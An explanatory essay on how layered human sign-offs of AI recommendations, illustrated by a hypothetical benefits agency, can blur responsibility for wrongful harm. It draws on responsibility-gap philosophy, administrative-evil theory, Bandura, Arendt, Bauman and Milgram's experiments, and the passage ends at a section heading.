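# How layered human relays of AI decisions can dissolve responsibility for harm

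## What a human relay is and when a person is responsible for a decision

Government agencies, banks, hospitals and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who receives a benefit, a loan, a treatment or a job. Many place staff between the system's output and the person it affects, an arrangement usually called a "human in the loop". *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the practice, says that AI developers often propose it as an answer to worries about bias and accountability, and that there has been too little examination of what the oversight actually means.

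A *relay* is a person who receives an AI output, or an order based on it, and passes it on, approves it or carries it out. A *chain* is the ordered set of people and systems between the output and the person it affects. Relays can catch a system's mistakes, but they can also make a harmful decision look supervised without changing it. Philosophers, psychologists, engineers and scholars of public administration have worked on parts of this problem, some long before AI. The literature on "administrative evil", for instance, concerns serious harm that people do by performing ordinary office roles.

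### A benefits chain

In a hypothetical benefits agency, a model recommends stopping payments in 1,000 cases each month, and 100 of those recommendations are wrong. An analyst forwards the list, a caseworker approves it, a team leader countersigns it, and a clerk sends the letters. If all four do only this, 100 people lose income they are owed, and the record shows that four staff members handled each decision.

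The phrase "human in the loop" covers the analyst and the clerk, who pass something on, as well as the caseworker and the team leader, who must sign before a decision can proceed. Whether a person passes something on or approves it does not settle whether they can change the outcome. If the caseworker's screen offers only "approve" and "return for processing", and processing sends the same recommendation back a day later, the caseworker has no power to change it. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, calls such options "pseudo-choices". But a manager who never opens a case may be able to change hundreds of outcomes by moving the score at which the model recommends a stop.

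*Oversight* requires someone who can understand an output, judge it and change what happens. *Rubber-stamping* is approval that would have been given whatever the output was. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Nicolas Spatola (2026) warns that American policymakers may mistake a human's presence for human judgment, and asks whether agencies want officials to interpret outputs or "merely ratify them".

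### How little a human step can contribute

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) makes these differences exact using oracle machines, a concept from computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute. An oracle machine is a program that follows its own rules but at certain points sends a question to an outside source and continues with the answer. Here the outside source is a person. The paper is concerned with how far the final output depends on the person's answers, so it counts a question as a "real query" only if different answers leave different sets of outputs possible. The power to halt the machine does not count by itself, because a halted machine produces no output.

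They then distinguish three arrangements. In *trivial monitoring*, the machine makes no real queries, and the person can only let it finish or stop it. In *endpoint action*, it makes exactly one query, at the end, and the person's answer becomes the output. In *involved interaction*, it makes more than one query, possibly without limit, and the person and machine take turns. Their example is a route planner, which might offer a driver one route to accept or refuse, offer several to choose from, or work out the journey with the driver from the start.

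A caseworker who can only approve or block each payment stop is therefore a trivial monitor. One who can choose to stop, reduce or continue the payment, or to ask for documents, performs an endpoint action. Involved interaction would need a system that prompted the caseworker for information during the process, such as whether a second address is a care home. On this account, the analyst and the clerk are not in the loop if they cannot stop anything, however often they handle the list.

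A "trivial" role can still be useful. Chiodo and colleagues describe the power to stop as a crucial safety role. In the benefits chain, a claimant keeps the money if the caseworker blocks the recommendation, so a caseworker with only a veto could in principle save all 100. Conversely, a person can answer many of a system's questions and barely affect the result. The classification describes what a person in a given role could do, which may differ from what that person does.

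Involving people more deeply also has a drawback. If the human makes a single decision at the end, an investigator can see what they did. After twenty exchanges between person and machine, each step is easier to explain, but it is much harder to tell which one caused the failure. Chiodo and colleagues consider this trade-off between explanation and attribution unavoidable.

### Cause, knowledge and control

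The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share: a causal connection between the person and the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act in a certain way. All three come in degrees, and when a letter is wrong, each applies differently to the four members of staff in the chain.

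Causation looks easy. If the letter cannot go out without each of the four steps, then all four people contribute to it. How much each contributes is harder. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, offer a measure of the human share:

Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X)

X is the person's action and Y is the machine's output. H(X) is the entropy of the action, which measures how uncertain an onlooker is about what the person will do. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains after the onlooker sees the output. A person who always follows the machine scores 0, and one whose actions are unrelated to its output scores 1.

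Suppose the agency has 10,000 claims, the model marks the usual 1,000 for stopping, and a perfect caseworker reverses only the 100 errors. The formula gives the caseworker a share of about 11%. A caseworker who decided every claim by tossing a coin would score 100%. The measure reflects how independent the caseworker is of the machine, not whether that independence improves the decisions. In one of Douer and Meyer's experiments, 60 students sorted items as intact or defective with a machine's help. Students with poor information and an accurate machine would have contributed 12% if they had used it well. They contributed 46% and did worse than if they had followed the machine.

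To meet the knowledge condition, a person may need to be aware of four things: what they are doing, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). Whether someone is aware of what they are doing depends on how they describe it. A clerk who thinks "I am posting the Tuesday batch" is doing the same thing as one who thinks "I am telling people that their income has stopped", but only the second is aware of the relevant fact. Awareness of consequences can be incomplete too. Suppose everyone in the office has learned from an audit that one recommendation in ten is wrong. They know that some letters will do harm, but not which ones. Philosophers disagree about whether that general belief is enough for blame or whether the person must have foreseen the particular kind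 of harm.

Most philosophers accept that ignorance does not fully excuse someone who ought to have found out, which counts against a caseworker who never opens the files. But some philosophers make a serious case that people are to blame for failing to check only if they knew at the time that the failure was wrong, and a caseworker trained to trust the list may never have thought it was. Workload also matters, since the caseworker has nine minutes for each file, assuming 150 working hours a month and no other duties.

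A chain's rules can change the control condition more directly than the other conditions. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) start from the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave this principle its familiar wording when he argued against it. On Jiang and Naumov's strict reading, a person could have done otherwise only if they had an action available that would have prevented the outcome whatever anyone else did.

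In one of Jiang and Naumov's examples, two factories stand on a river, and the fish die only if both pollute. Either factory could have saved the fish by not polluting, so both are responsible. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion, meaning that several parties are responsible at once; psychologists use "diffusion of responsibility" for people's tendency to feel and do less when others share a task. In another example, a prisoner on death row seeks clemency, which in many American states needs the support of both a board and the governor. The board decides first. If it refuses, the governor cannot overrule it, but the board could not have guaranteed the prisoner's life by agreeing, since the governor might still have said no. The prisoner dies and neither party meets the test for responsibility, so there is a responsibility gap even though no machine is involved.

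The benefits agency can produce either result by changing one rule. If any of the four may block a letter, all four are responsible for every wrong letter. If a payment continues only when the caseworker and the team leader both mark the recommendation as an error, and the caseworker marks nothing, nobody is responsible. These results depend partly on the strict reading, which ignores a caseworker whose objection would have succeeded nine times in ten, though most people would think that relevant. On a different reading, which Jiang and Naumov also describe, the board and the governor are both responsible if each took a step that by itself ensured the death.

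The caseworker comes closest to meeting all the ordinary conditions for responsibility, provided the veto works and there is time to open the file. A team leader who sees only a total has control but little knowledge. The analyst may know the error rate better than anyone but be able to act on it only by sending the list with a warning. The clerk causes the harm most directly but probably has the least knowledge and control.

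### Responsible, feeling responsible, blamed, liable

Being responsible means meeting the conditions just set out, while feeling responsible is a state of mind that researchers usually measure by asking people about it. Faas and colleagues had people rate their own moral responsibility on a seven-point scale, and asked separately whether they had caused the outcome and what they had known. The feeling can follow a person's actual responsibility quite closely. Douer and Meyer's less accurate students rated their responsibility at 4.3 out of 7 with a poor machine and 2.5 with a good one, roughly in line with the fall in their actual share. Even so, their ratings depended more on how good the machine seemed than on how much they actually contributed.

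Blame comes from other people and can fall on someone who controlled very little. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in that position. Legal liability, by contrast, determines who must pay or face a penalty, and the law can impose it without fault. According to *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), European Union rules spread liability across the provider of an AI system, the organisation that deploys it and the human overseer, and the revised Product Liability Directive treats the provider as a manufacturer.

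These four can occur in almost any combination. The clerk may feel guilty about a letter for which nobody could reasonably blame a clerk, while the agency pays compensation and the caseworker, who could have stopped the letter, feels little guilt. An experiment showing that people feel less responsible when they act as part of a chain therefore does not prove that they are less responsible, or that a court would let them off.

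### The responsibility gap and its critics

*The responsibility gap* (2004), by the philosopher Andreas Matthias, gives the best-known argument that AI leaves nobody responsible for harm. Matthias argued that responsibility requires prediction and control, and that people can no longer predict or control how machines behave when they learn from their surroundings. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms that traditional concepts of responsibility cannot assign to anyone.

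Critics reply that someone chose to use the machine. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) discusses the standard case of a commander whose autonomous weapon kills the wrong person. The commander had both control and knowledge, because he or she could have left the weapon switched off and could foresee that a weapon acting by itself might make errors. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) similarly holds the designer responsible for how the system performs, while the physician and the hospital usually share responsibility for its use. The reply is strong against a benefits director who switches on a model after reading that a tenth of its recommendations are wrong. It is weaker where people could foresee only that errors might happen, because that is true of every programme an official launches. Those cases also require a standard of acceptable error, which the reply does not provide.

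Kiener goes further in *AI and Responsibility*, arguing that many people are responsible in cases where Matthias found no one. By responsibility he means answerability, the duty to account for one's conduct to those it harmed. On his view, anyone who caused a harm they had an obligation to guard against is answerable for it, even without fault. A careful lorry driver who hits a child through bad luck may deserve no blame but still owes the parents an answer. For Kiener, the practical difficulty is dealing with so many answerable people at once. If a claimant wrongly loses a benefit, the analyst, the caseworker, the team leader, the clerk, the director and the vendor may all owe an explanation, and each can suggest asking one of the others.

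Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that bureaucracies and corporations produced gaps in culpability long before machine learning. They did so through what political theorists call the *problem of many hands*, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the AI version reduces to that problem or to the question of whether groups can be responsible as groups. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci still think AI can make matters worse. Opaque systems add new excuses, and they can leave a caseworker unable to tell a claimant why the payment stopped, which is a failure of accountability even if nobody is to blame.

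Automation can also move the real decision out of the chain, while the people left in it still sign off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing describes how discretion in public administration has passed from "street-level" officials, who meet the public, to "system-level" ones, the managers and computer experts who turn policy into code.

How many errors those signatures prevent depends on whether each signer checks the recommendation. If the caseworker and the team leader each catch half of the errors that reach them, the 100 wrong recommendations fall to 50 and then to 25. If the caseworker approves because the team leader will look, and the team leader countersigns because the caseworker has looked, all 100 go out with both signatures. The organisation chart is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether an added person adds a check or only makes it harder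 to tell who is responsible.

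## Administrative evil: how ordinary office work can hide harm

A caseworker who signs off on 100 wrong payment stops a month may be neither lazy nor cruel, and may think the job is going well. For cases like this, the public administration scholars Guy Adams and Danny Balfour introduced the term *administrative evil* in 1998. It means serious harm that people do, or help to do, in ordinary organisational roles without seeing it as wrong. *Unmasking Administrative Evil* launched the theory, and its fifth edition (Balfour, Adams and Nickels, 2020) gives the current version.

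Balfour and colleagues argue that few people are openly invited to do evil. Instead, people take on a technical or expert role that grows in stages, is described in respectable language, and sometimes serves a good cause. Balfour and colleagues call such features "masks" because they hide the harm from the people who do it. They write mainly about government, but they think the same thing happens in companies, and they mention the tobacco industry and Facebook's role in the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar.

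### Degrees of harm and degrees of knowledge

The theory places wrongdoing on a continuum from a slightly hurtful white lie to the Holocaust. Acts also differ in how aware the person is of doing wrong. *Combating Administrative Evil* (Vinzant, 2019) quotes the theory's definition, which limits administrative evil to the part of the continuum where people contribute to evil without recognising that they are doing anything wrong.

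Vinzant applies this to the United States policy of separating migrant children from their parents at the southern border. Vinzant argues that senior officials probably knew the policy was cruel, so their conduct was openly evil, while some of the staff who carried it out may not have recognised what they were part of. One chain can therefore contain both kinds of people. In the benefits agency, a director who has read the audit and tolerates the errors because they save money is a knowing wrongdoer. The clerk who thinks only about posting the Tuesday batch is much closer to what Adams and Balfour meant by administrative evil.

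Adams has described the typical participants as mid-level workers with no executive power. According to *Abu Ghraib torture scandal reveals administrative evil*, a news item about his research, they carry out activities that seem ordinary, and reasonable people recognize the harm only in retrospect. This reliance on hindsight later becomes a problem for the theory.

### How stopping a payment comes to look like good work

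*Technical rationality* is a way of judging work by its method, efficiency and expertise without examining its purpose. Suppose the agency's model gives every claimant a risk score from 0 to 100 and sends everyone above 80 to the caseworker. Staff will then discuss whether the threshold should be 80 or 82, how fast caseworkers clear the list, and whether the scores have drifted since last year. These questions are sensible and can be answered, so they take up the meetings. Nobody's job includes asking whether a missed interview is a good enough reason to take away someone's rent money.

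The score also determines which claimants the staff think about. Chichet argues in *AI in UK Public Services* that algorithmic systems are changing which cases officials see first, which risks they can act on, and how easily people can contest a decision. The caseworker sees a claimant who scores 95 as a suspected problem but doesn't see one who scores 10 and receives too little money.

If the agency also sets a target of 1,000 stops a month, a caseworker who reads every file carefully and reverses the 100 errors finishes 10% short. If all 1,000 stops go through and the average payment is $600, the agency's dashboard shows monthly savings of $600,000, including $60,000 the agency owes claimants. If only 20 of the 100 people wrongly stopped appeal and win, the recorded error rate is 2%, although the true rate is 10%. Each figure is correct under its own definition, but a manager could read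 all of them without learning that 80 people are still going without money they are owed.

Each role then covers only part of the work. The analyst is responsible for data quality, the caseworker for approvals and the clerk for the mail, and each can meet a professional standard without considering the whole. This creates the problem of many hands, but Adams and Balfour mainly stress that people who are competent in a narrow role feel they are doing right.

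Neutral language can also hide harm. A claimant might miss her interview because she is in hospital, and the system records her as "non-compliant". The label is accurate about the appointment, but on the caseworker's screen it describes her and suggests that she chose not to come. By the time the clerk sees the case, it reads "non-compliant, high risk, cease", with no mention of her hospital stay, the one fact that would have changed the decision. *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration*, which draws on cases of automated eligibility and sanctioning, similarly argues that tools that work from statistical regularities can mishandle atypical cases.

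The last step is *moral inversion*, which means describing a harmful act as good or necessary so that people take part with a clear conscience. The agency might tell its staff that each stop protects public money for people in real need. This is partly true, since 900 of the 1,000 stops are correct, and a partly true justification is harder to resist than a plain lie. Once staff accept it, the caseworker who reverses 100 decisions looks soft on fraud to colleagues.

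The steps need not come in this order, and other writers list more of them. *Reaching Into the Dark Side of Organisations*, a literature review by Virtanen, Lehtonen and Raisio (2022), adds faith in technological progress, the habit of looking for individual culprits, and the denial of mistakes. It also notes one author's finding that scholars cite technical rationality more than any other mask.

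### Surplus populations and the cases in the book

Adams and Balfour think the danger is greatest for what they call *surplus populations*, people who lack the basic protections and rights that citizens of a democracy normally have, and whom officials come to see as a problem to be solved. Adams and Balfour have applied the idea to welfare, drug and immigration policy. A claimant without savings, a lawyer or a fixed address fits the description fairly well. She can do little to correct the agency's picture of her, so officials rarely learn that it is wrong.

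Their central case is the Holocaust, in which ordinary professions and public institutions contributed to genocide through recognisable administrative work. Earlier editions followed German rocket engineers from Peenemünde and the slave-labour camp at Mittelbau-Dora to the American space programme, then discussed the losses of the shuttles Challenger and Columbia. Another chapter covered the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War.

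Adams, Balfour and Reed (2006) applied the theory to the abuse of detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. In *Abu Ghraib, administrative evil, and moral inversion*, they asked whether a few "bad apples" had abused their power or whether the setting had masked the evil of torture from those who took part. Balfour told Grand Valley State University's news service that the book could help explain how such abuse happens without direct orders, because what later emerges as evil looks "mundane, normal and even good" in its early stages.

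The fifth edition adds the water disaster in Flint, Michigan, which is closer to the benefits chain. In 2014 the city, then under a state-appointed emergency manager, began drawing its water from a local river to save money. Officials did not have the water treated to prevent corrosion, and lead from old pipes entered the supply of a poor, majority-Black city. This could happen without any official wanting it. The emergency manager's task was to repair the city's finances, and the switch looked like a success by that measure.

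A theory that covers death camps, shuttle accidents and municipal water could blur the difference between a state that sets out to murder and one that harms people through negligence. Many people would also say that evil requires an intention to harm, which would make "administrative evil" nearly a contradiction. Adams and Balfour can answer that the continuum already separates these cases by scale and knowledge, but ranking the cases does not show that the same process produced them all.

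### Weber's impersonal office and Arendt's rule by nobody

In the early twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of bureaucracy. Lee's *Artificial Intelligence & Power Politics* quotes his claim that a bureaucracy develops more perfectly the more it is "dehumanized", by which he meant that it removes love, hatred and every other personal feeling from official business. He reasonably counted this as a strength, since a caseworker who decides by rule can't stop a payment out of dislike or continue one as a favor to a cousin.

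The same impersonality gives officials little to fall back on when a rule is wrong. *Prevention and Public Servants* (Bélisle, 2023), a master's paper on administrative evil, starts from Weber's description of most officials as "only a small cog in a ceaselessly moving mechanism". In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), Weber said that officials should object to an order they think mistaken, but that if their superior insists, their honour lies in carrying it out as though they agreed. *Resisting illiberalism* (Bauer, 2026) warns that this kind of neutrality risks making officials passive executors, and draws on Hegel for a better ethic. A caseworker whose screen has no field for objections cannot raise the objection Weber expected.

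In her essay "Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship", the political philosopher Hannah Arendt described bureaucracy as rule by nobody, and thought this made it perhaps the cruellest form of rule. China Heritage's *Xu Zhangrun vs. Tsinghua University* reprints the essay. Under a tyrant, people at least know who made the decision that harms them. In a bureaucracy, a claimant who asks why her payment stopped may hear about a policy, a score and a procedure without ever meeting anyone who made the decision.

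Arendt did not accept this as an excuse for the people inside the system. She argued that when a defendant pleads that he was only a cog, the court can ask why he became one or remained one. She also thought it a mistake to say that adults "obey" in politics as children do, because an adult who does what an authority demands is supporting it. Her view implies that several people were responsible, even though the bureaucracy she described keeps claimants from finding one.

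### What AI adds to the theory

Matthew Young, Johannes Himmelreich, Justin Bullock and Kyoung-Cheol Kim extended the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Evil* (2021). They reinterpret it through agency theory, which economists use to study what goes wrong when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who knows more. Adverse selection occurs when the principal picks a bad agent because it can't judge the agent's quality beforehand. Moral hazard occurs when the agent can take less care because the principal can't see what it does afterwards.

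Both problems are easy to find in the benefits chain. An agency that buys a model whose errors it can't examine is exposed to adverse selection, and a director who can't tell a nine-minute approval from a nine-second one is exposed to moral hazard. This version of the theory is less dramatic than the original but probably more useful, because an auditor can find out who lacks which information, while "evil" is hard to look for in an office.

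Young and his co-authors also separate three levels at which harm can arise: the individual, the organisation and the wider culture. In the benefits agency, an individual problem would be a caseworker who can't tell why the model scored a claimant at 95. An organisational problem would be a bonus for clearing the list. A cultural problem would be a widespread belief among ministers and voters that a number from a computer is fairer than an official's opinion. Each problem needs a different remedy, since training the caseworker wouldn't remove the bonus.

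Their six propositions reflect their view that AI could lower the risk of unnecessary harm as well as raise it. A model that treated every missed interview alike might protect claimants from an official who disliked foreigners. A manager with good records of the model's decisions could find a pattern of wrongful stops that nobody noticed on paper.

*AI and bureaucratic discretion* (2023) compares AI systems to street-level officials and argues that they often behave like indifferent ones. It also warns that AI systems make an agency's moral dispositions uniform. Among 50 human caseworkers, some will be suspicious and some sympathetic, so a claimant who has bad luck with one may do better with the next. If all 50 follow the same model, the claimant meets the same indifference each time. The variety among human officials is also unfair in its own way, and Weber would have wanted to remove it.

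Other scholars see government AI as less new. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024) treats it as continuing and intensifying the process Weber described, in which calculation and efficiency replace tradition and emotion as grounds for action. It observes that much current criticism of AI repeats old criticism of bureaucracy.

Heidelberg (2026) argues in *Obeying Nobody* that modern bureaucracy creates the structural conditions for what Arendt called the "banality of evil" by systematically replacing judgment with procedure. On this view, dehumanisation becomes "superhumanization", a technical attempt to rise above human thought, which AI now makes real. Heidelberg therefore sees administrative evil as the ordinary moral condition of administration, and thoughtlessness as part of its design.

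If Heidelberg is right, an agency can't deal with administrative evil by finding the bad office and correcting it. But the same procedures that wrongly stop payments also deliver pensions on time to millions of people, and a concept that applies equally to both can't explain why one office does harm and another doesn't. *How Government and AI Cannot Be Allied* rejects the premise, arguing that it is a mistake to see public bureaucracies as machines governed by procedure, and that the responsible use of AI requires highly cultivated administrators. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, also deny that AI must dissolve responsibility. Where AI creates "ethics sinks", in which responsibility dissipates, they blame how people designed the structure. Their explanation seems to fit the benefits chain better, because somebody chose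 the target, the threshold and the word "non-compliant".

### Dubnick's critique

The best-known attack on the theory is Dubnick's (2000) *Spirited Dialogue*, a review written for a *Public Administration Review* forum on the book. By Virtanen and colleagues' account, Dubnick's main complaints were that Adams and Balfour offered little empirical evidence to connect their facts to their theoretical claims, treated evil as an independent historical force that grows out of technical rationality, and turned civil servants into "unknowing and complicitous agents" by giving so much weight to moral inversion and the manipulation of language. Cropf and Kuhn, who apply the theory to universities, trace the dispute to method. They say Dubnick thought that critical theory, the tradition Adams and Balfour brought into public administration, was not rigorous enough to support their argument.

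Adams and Balfour replied in the same forum, where Margaret Vickers and Hubert Locke also defended them. Vickers conceded that the phenomenon might not be new but credited them with identifying it. The book also partly answers Dubnick. In it, Adams and Balfour deny that they are attacking public servants and say they want officials to develop a historical awareness of what the state can do, so that officials can refuse to be accomplices. The theory is therefore partly a warning. A warning can be worth giving before anyone has measured the danger, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence.

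Six years later, Dubnick and Justice (2006) argued in *Accountability and the Evil of Administrative Ethics* that evil is a socially constructed category, specific to particular circumstances and moral communities. They point to the paradox that when people punish what they consider evil, a later generation may call the punishment evil. With benefit fraud, for example, some voters regard a lenient agency as a party to theft, while others regard a strict one as cruel to the poor. If administrative evil is whatever reasonable people condemn in retrospect, a caseworker can't use the concept to judge a decision while making it.

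More than twenty years after the first edition, Virtanen and colleagues still found it unclear whether administrative evil was a properly defined concept, an empirically tested theory or "simply an abstract construct". They also complained that its users had isolated it from the rest of organisation theory. Part of the difficulty is that almost any behaviour can fit the concept. A caseworker's lack of guilt can be taken as a sign that the evil is masked, but guilt can also be made to fit, as a sign that the caseworker has begun to see it.

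The theory's individual steps are easier to test than the whole. An agency could show half of its caseworkers the label "non-compliant" and the other half "missed interview, in hospital", with the same score and the same target. If both groups approved the same number of wrong stops, the wording would not have the effect the theory predicts, and the target or the caseworkers' opinions about claimants would be a more likely explanation.

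### Moral disengagement and the South African torturers

The psychologist Albert Bandura offered a rival, more specific explanation. He argued that people usually refrain from doing harm because they would condemn themselves for it. He used the term *moral disengagement* for the ways people avoid this self-condemnation while keeping their moral standards. He described eight such ways, and a caseworker in the benefits chain could use all of them.

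| Bandura's mechanism | What the caseworker might think |
|---|---|
| Moral justification | Stopping payments protects people in real need. |
| Euphemistic labelling | I process cessations. |
| Advantageous comparison | The old system made twice as many mistakes. |
| Displacement of responsibility | The director told us to follow the model. |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Four of us handle every case. |
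| Disregard or distortion of consequences | They can always appeal. |
| Dehumanisation | This is another high-risk case. |
| Attribution of blame | She should have come to the interview. |

Bandura's moral justification is nearly the same as Adams and Balfour's moral inversion, and both theories cover euphemism and dehumanisation. But Adams and Balfour describe people who don't see the wrong, while Bandura describes people who find a way to quiet a conscience that would object.

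Einolf (2025), in *Administrative evil and moral disengagement*, tested both theories using testimony from perpetrators of torture. They gave it between 1996 and 2000 to South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated abuses under apartheid. The testimony supported moral inversion, since the perpetrators said they had believed their actions were morally justified. It also supported displacement of responsibility, since they shifted responsibility to people above and below them in the chain of command.

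Einolf found no support for diffusion of responsibility. The torturers expected officials outside their chain of command to disapprove, and tried to hide what they were doing from them. If diffusion had been at work, he reasoned, they would have taken those officials' silence as approval.

The torturers' concealment is hard to reconcile with Adams and Balfour's picture of a person who sees nothing wrong in what he does. Someone who hides an act knows that other people would think it wrong, even if he thinks it right himself. These torturers had inverted their morality but were still aware of the ordinary kind, which fits Bandura's picture better.

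The testimony also has an obvious bias. Perpetrators who wanted amnesty had to make a full disclosure and show that they had acted for a political objective, and the law required the amnesty committee to consider whether they had followed orders. Applicants therefore had good reason to mention both a cause and a superior, whatever their actual motives. Their admissions of concealment are probably more trustworthy, because they were less useful to them. Einolf tested one form of diffusion, in which perpetrators read outsiders' silence as consent. Evidence from torture chambers does little to confirm or rule out another form, in which a team leader countersigns a case because three colleagues also handle it.

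### Conviction at the desk

The idea of the thoughtless official entered popular culture through Arendt's *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), her report on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the Nazi death camps. She found him unable to think from anyone else's point of view, and coined the phrase "the banality of evil". The first reports of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments appeared the same year. According to the Hannah Arendt Center's *Obedience and Political Affairs*, many readers took Arendt to mean that the individual had disappeared into a mass movement.

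Historians have since seriously undermined that picture of Eichmann. In *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), Bettina Stangneth drew on his notes and recordings from his years in hiding in Argentina. In 1957 he told a circle of sympathisers there that he would have been satisfied if the Nazis had killed all 10.3 million Jews he believed were within their reach. In court, with his life at stake, he played the part of a minor functionary. Arendt's own book reports that he resisted Heinrich Himmler's efforts to halt the killing late in the war. She attributed this to a conscience that treated Hitler's will as law, but his resistance is hard to reconcile with the picture of a man who simply did as his superiors told him.

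Eichmann was not unusual in this. Michael Wildt, in *An Uncompromising Generation* (2002), studied more than 200 leading members of the Reich Security Main Office, which directed much of the persecution and murder. Many were university graduates who had belonged to the radical nationalist right as students, and they moved between desks in Berlin and killing units in the east. Bélisle reports a compatible argument from the economists Albert Breton and Ronald Wintrobe, who held in 1986 that Nazi subordinates competed with one another to advance the goals of superiors they trusted, and that this makes their guilt easy to establish. Such initiative extended well beyond the civil service, with football clubs and musical societies willingly expelling their Jewish members.

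The theory fits lower-ranking officials better. The historian Raul Hilberg showed that the German railways billed the deportations much like any other group travel, charging the SS a one-way third-class fare for each person, half fare for children under ten, and a reduced rate for large groups. A clerk who worked out such a bill was applying an ordinary tariff. Even for these officials, the records show how they treated the work but reveal much less about what they knew or believed, because routine paperwork is equally compatible with ignorance, indifference and approval.

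Arendt's critics and defenders agree that comparisons between such officials and the staff of a modern agency need care. *Algorithmic Governance and the Banality of Evil* (Jun and Lee, 2026) applies her ideas to government by algorithm, but it expressly disclaims moral equivalence and compares only mechanisms, such as reducing people to functional categories. The historical evidence also bears on those mechanisms. A caseworker who approves the list because the label "non-compliant" hides a claimant's hospital stay may well stop once the file mentions it, but one who believes that most claimants are cheats may sign anyway.

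## Distance from the person harmed

*Moral distance* is separation from the affected person, in space, time, procedure or knowledge, that weakens concern for them. Nobody in the benefits chain needs to meet a claimant. The analyst sees a row in a list, the caseworker sees a score and a label, the team leader sees a total, and the clerk sees an envelope. The caseworker would probably find it harder to tell a woman just out of hospital, face to face, that her rent money had stopped than to click "approve".

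The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman made this idea central to *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989). He argued that modern organisations put so many intermediaries between the start of an act and its victims that hardly anyone experiences the whole of it. An official can sign an order without seeing its effects, and leave it to be carried out by someone who had no part in the decision. Bauman called this the "mediation of action", a term he took from the philosopher John Lachs. He thought moral feeling depends on being near other people and fades as they move out of sight, so an organisation can do cruel things without employing cruel people.

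### What an AI score puts between official and claimant

Physical distance is the most familiar kind. The claimant lives across town, where the caseworker can't see or hear her. Temporal distance separates an act from its effect, as when a caseworker approves a stop on Tuesday and the claimant misses her rent three weeks later. Procedural distance consists of the people, forms and systems between the caseworker and the claimant. Informational distance is the gap between what happened to the claimant and what the relay knows about it. A caseworker who telephones claimants from another city may know far more about them than one who works next door to the waiting room and sees only "95, non-compliant".

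A risk score mainly adds informational distance, because it reduces the claimant's file to a number that leaves out the hospital stay. It also adds procedural distance, because a model now processes the claimant's circumstances before any official looks at them. Physical distance stays the same unless the agency uses the score to replace interviews, which it might be tempted to do to save money. The score could lengthen or shorten the time between the missed appointment and the letter, and a model that runs overnight may shorten it.

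In *Moral Distance, AI, and the Ethics of Care* (2023), Carolina Villegas-Galaviz and Kirsten Martin distinguish proximity distance, which lies in space, time and culture, from bureaucratic distance, which comes from hierarchy, complex processes and the use of general principles without regard to the particular person. They argue that AI increases both, because it reduces face-to-face contact and makes decisions part of a process that people don't always understand. To counter this, they propose the ethics of care, a moral theory that starts from relationships and the needs of particular people. A care ethicist would object to a rule that treats every missed interview alike, even if the rule were accurate on average. Because the argument is conceptual, an agency can't use it to estimate how much less its officials care about claimants they know only by score.

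Informational distance can also cause harm without weakening anyone's concern, since even a kind caseworker can't act on a hospital stay she never learns about. Most experiments on distance instead test whether people who know they are hurting someone mind it less when they are further away.

### What happened when Milgram moved the victim

Bauman drew heavily on the obedience experiments that Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University in 1961 and 1962. An experimenter told each participant, the "teacher", to give a "learner" a stronger electric shock after every mistake in a memory test. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake, but labels on the machine ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock". In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) reported that 26 of 40 participants continued to the strongest shock, 450 volts.

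Milgram eventually ran 23 versions, many of which he designed to find out what made people stop. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the counts against his handwritten data sheets. These are the versions that bear most on distance and on chains:

| What Milgram changed | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switch while the participant read out the questions | 37 of 40 |
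| Learner in another room, no cries | 26 of 40 |
| Learner in another room, cries audible | 25 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Participant held the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Learner was a friend or relative of the participant | 3 of 20 |
| Two other teachers pressed the participant to obey | 29 of 40 |
| Two other teachers refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Experimenter left and told the participant to continue alone | 9 of 40 |
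| Experimenter left recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
| Participant chose the shock level | 1 of 40 |

The general pattern fits Bauman. Obedience fell by more than half from the condition where the learner was silent in another room to the one where the participant held down his hand. But the decline was uneven. Adding the learner's screams reduced the number who obeyed by one, and bringing him into the room reduced it by nine more. The further drop from 16 to 12, when participants had to hold his hand down, could easily be chance in groups of this size.

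In Milgram's series, the screams came closest to giving participants extra information about the victim, and they made almost no difference to obedience. This weakens the case for using Milgram to show that an AI score makes officials callous, because a score mainly removes information. But it isn't a clean test, because participants who heard no screams could still read the labels on the machine, so they knew far more about the harm than a caseworker who sees only the number 95.

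### The participant who didn't press the switch

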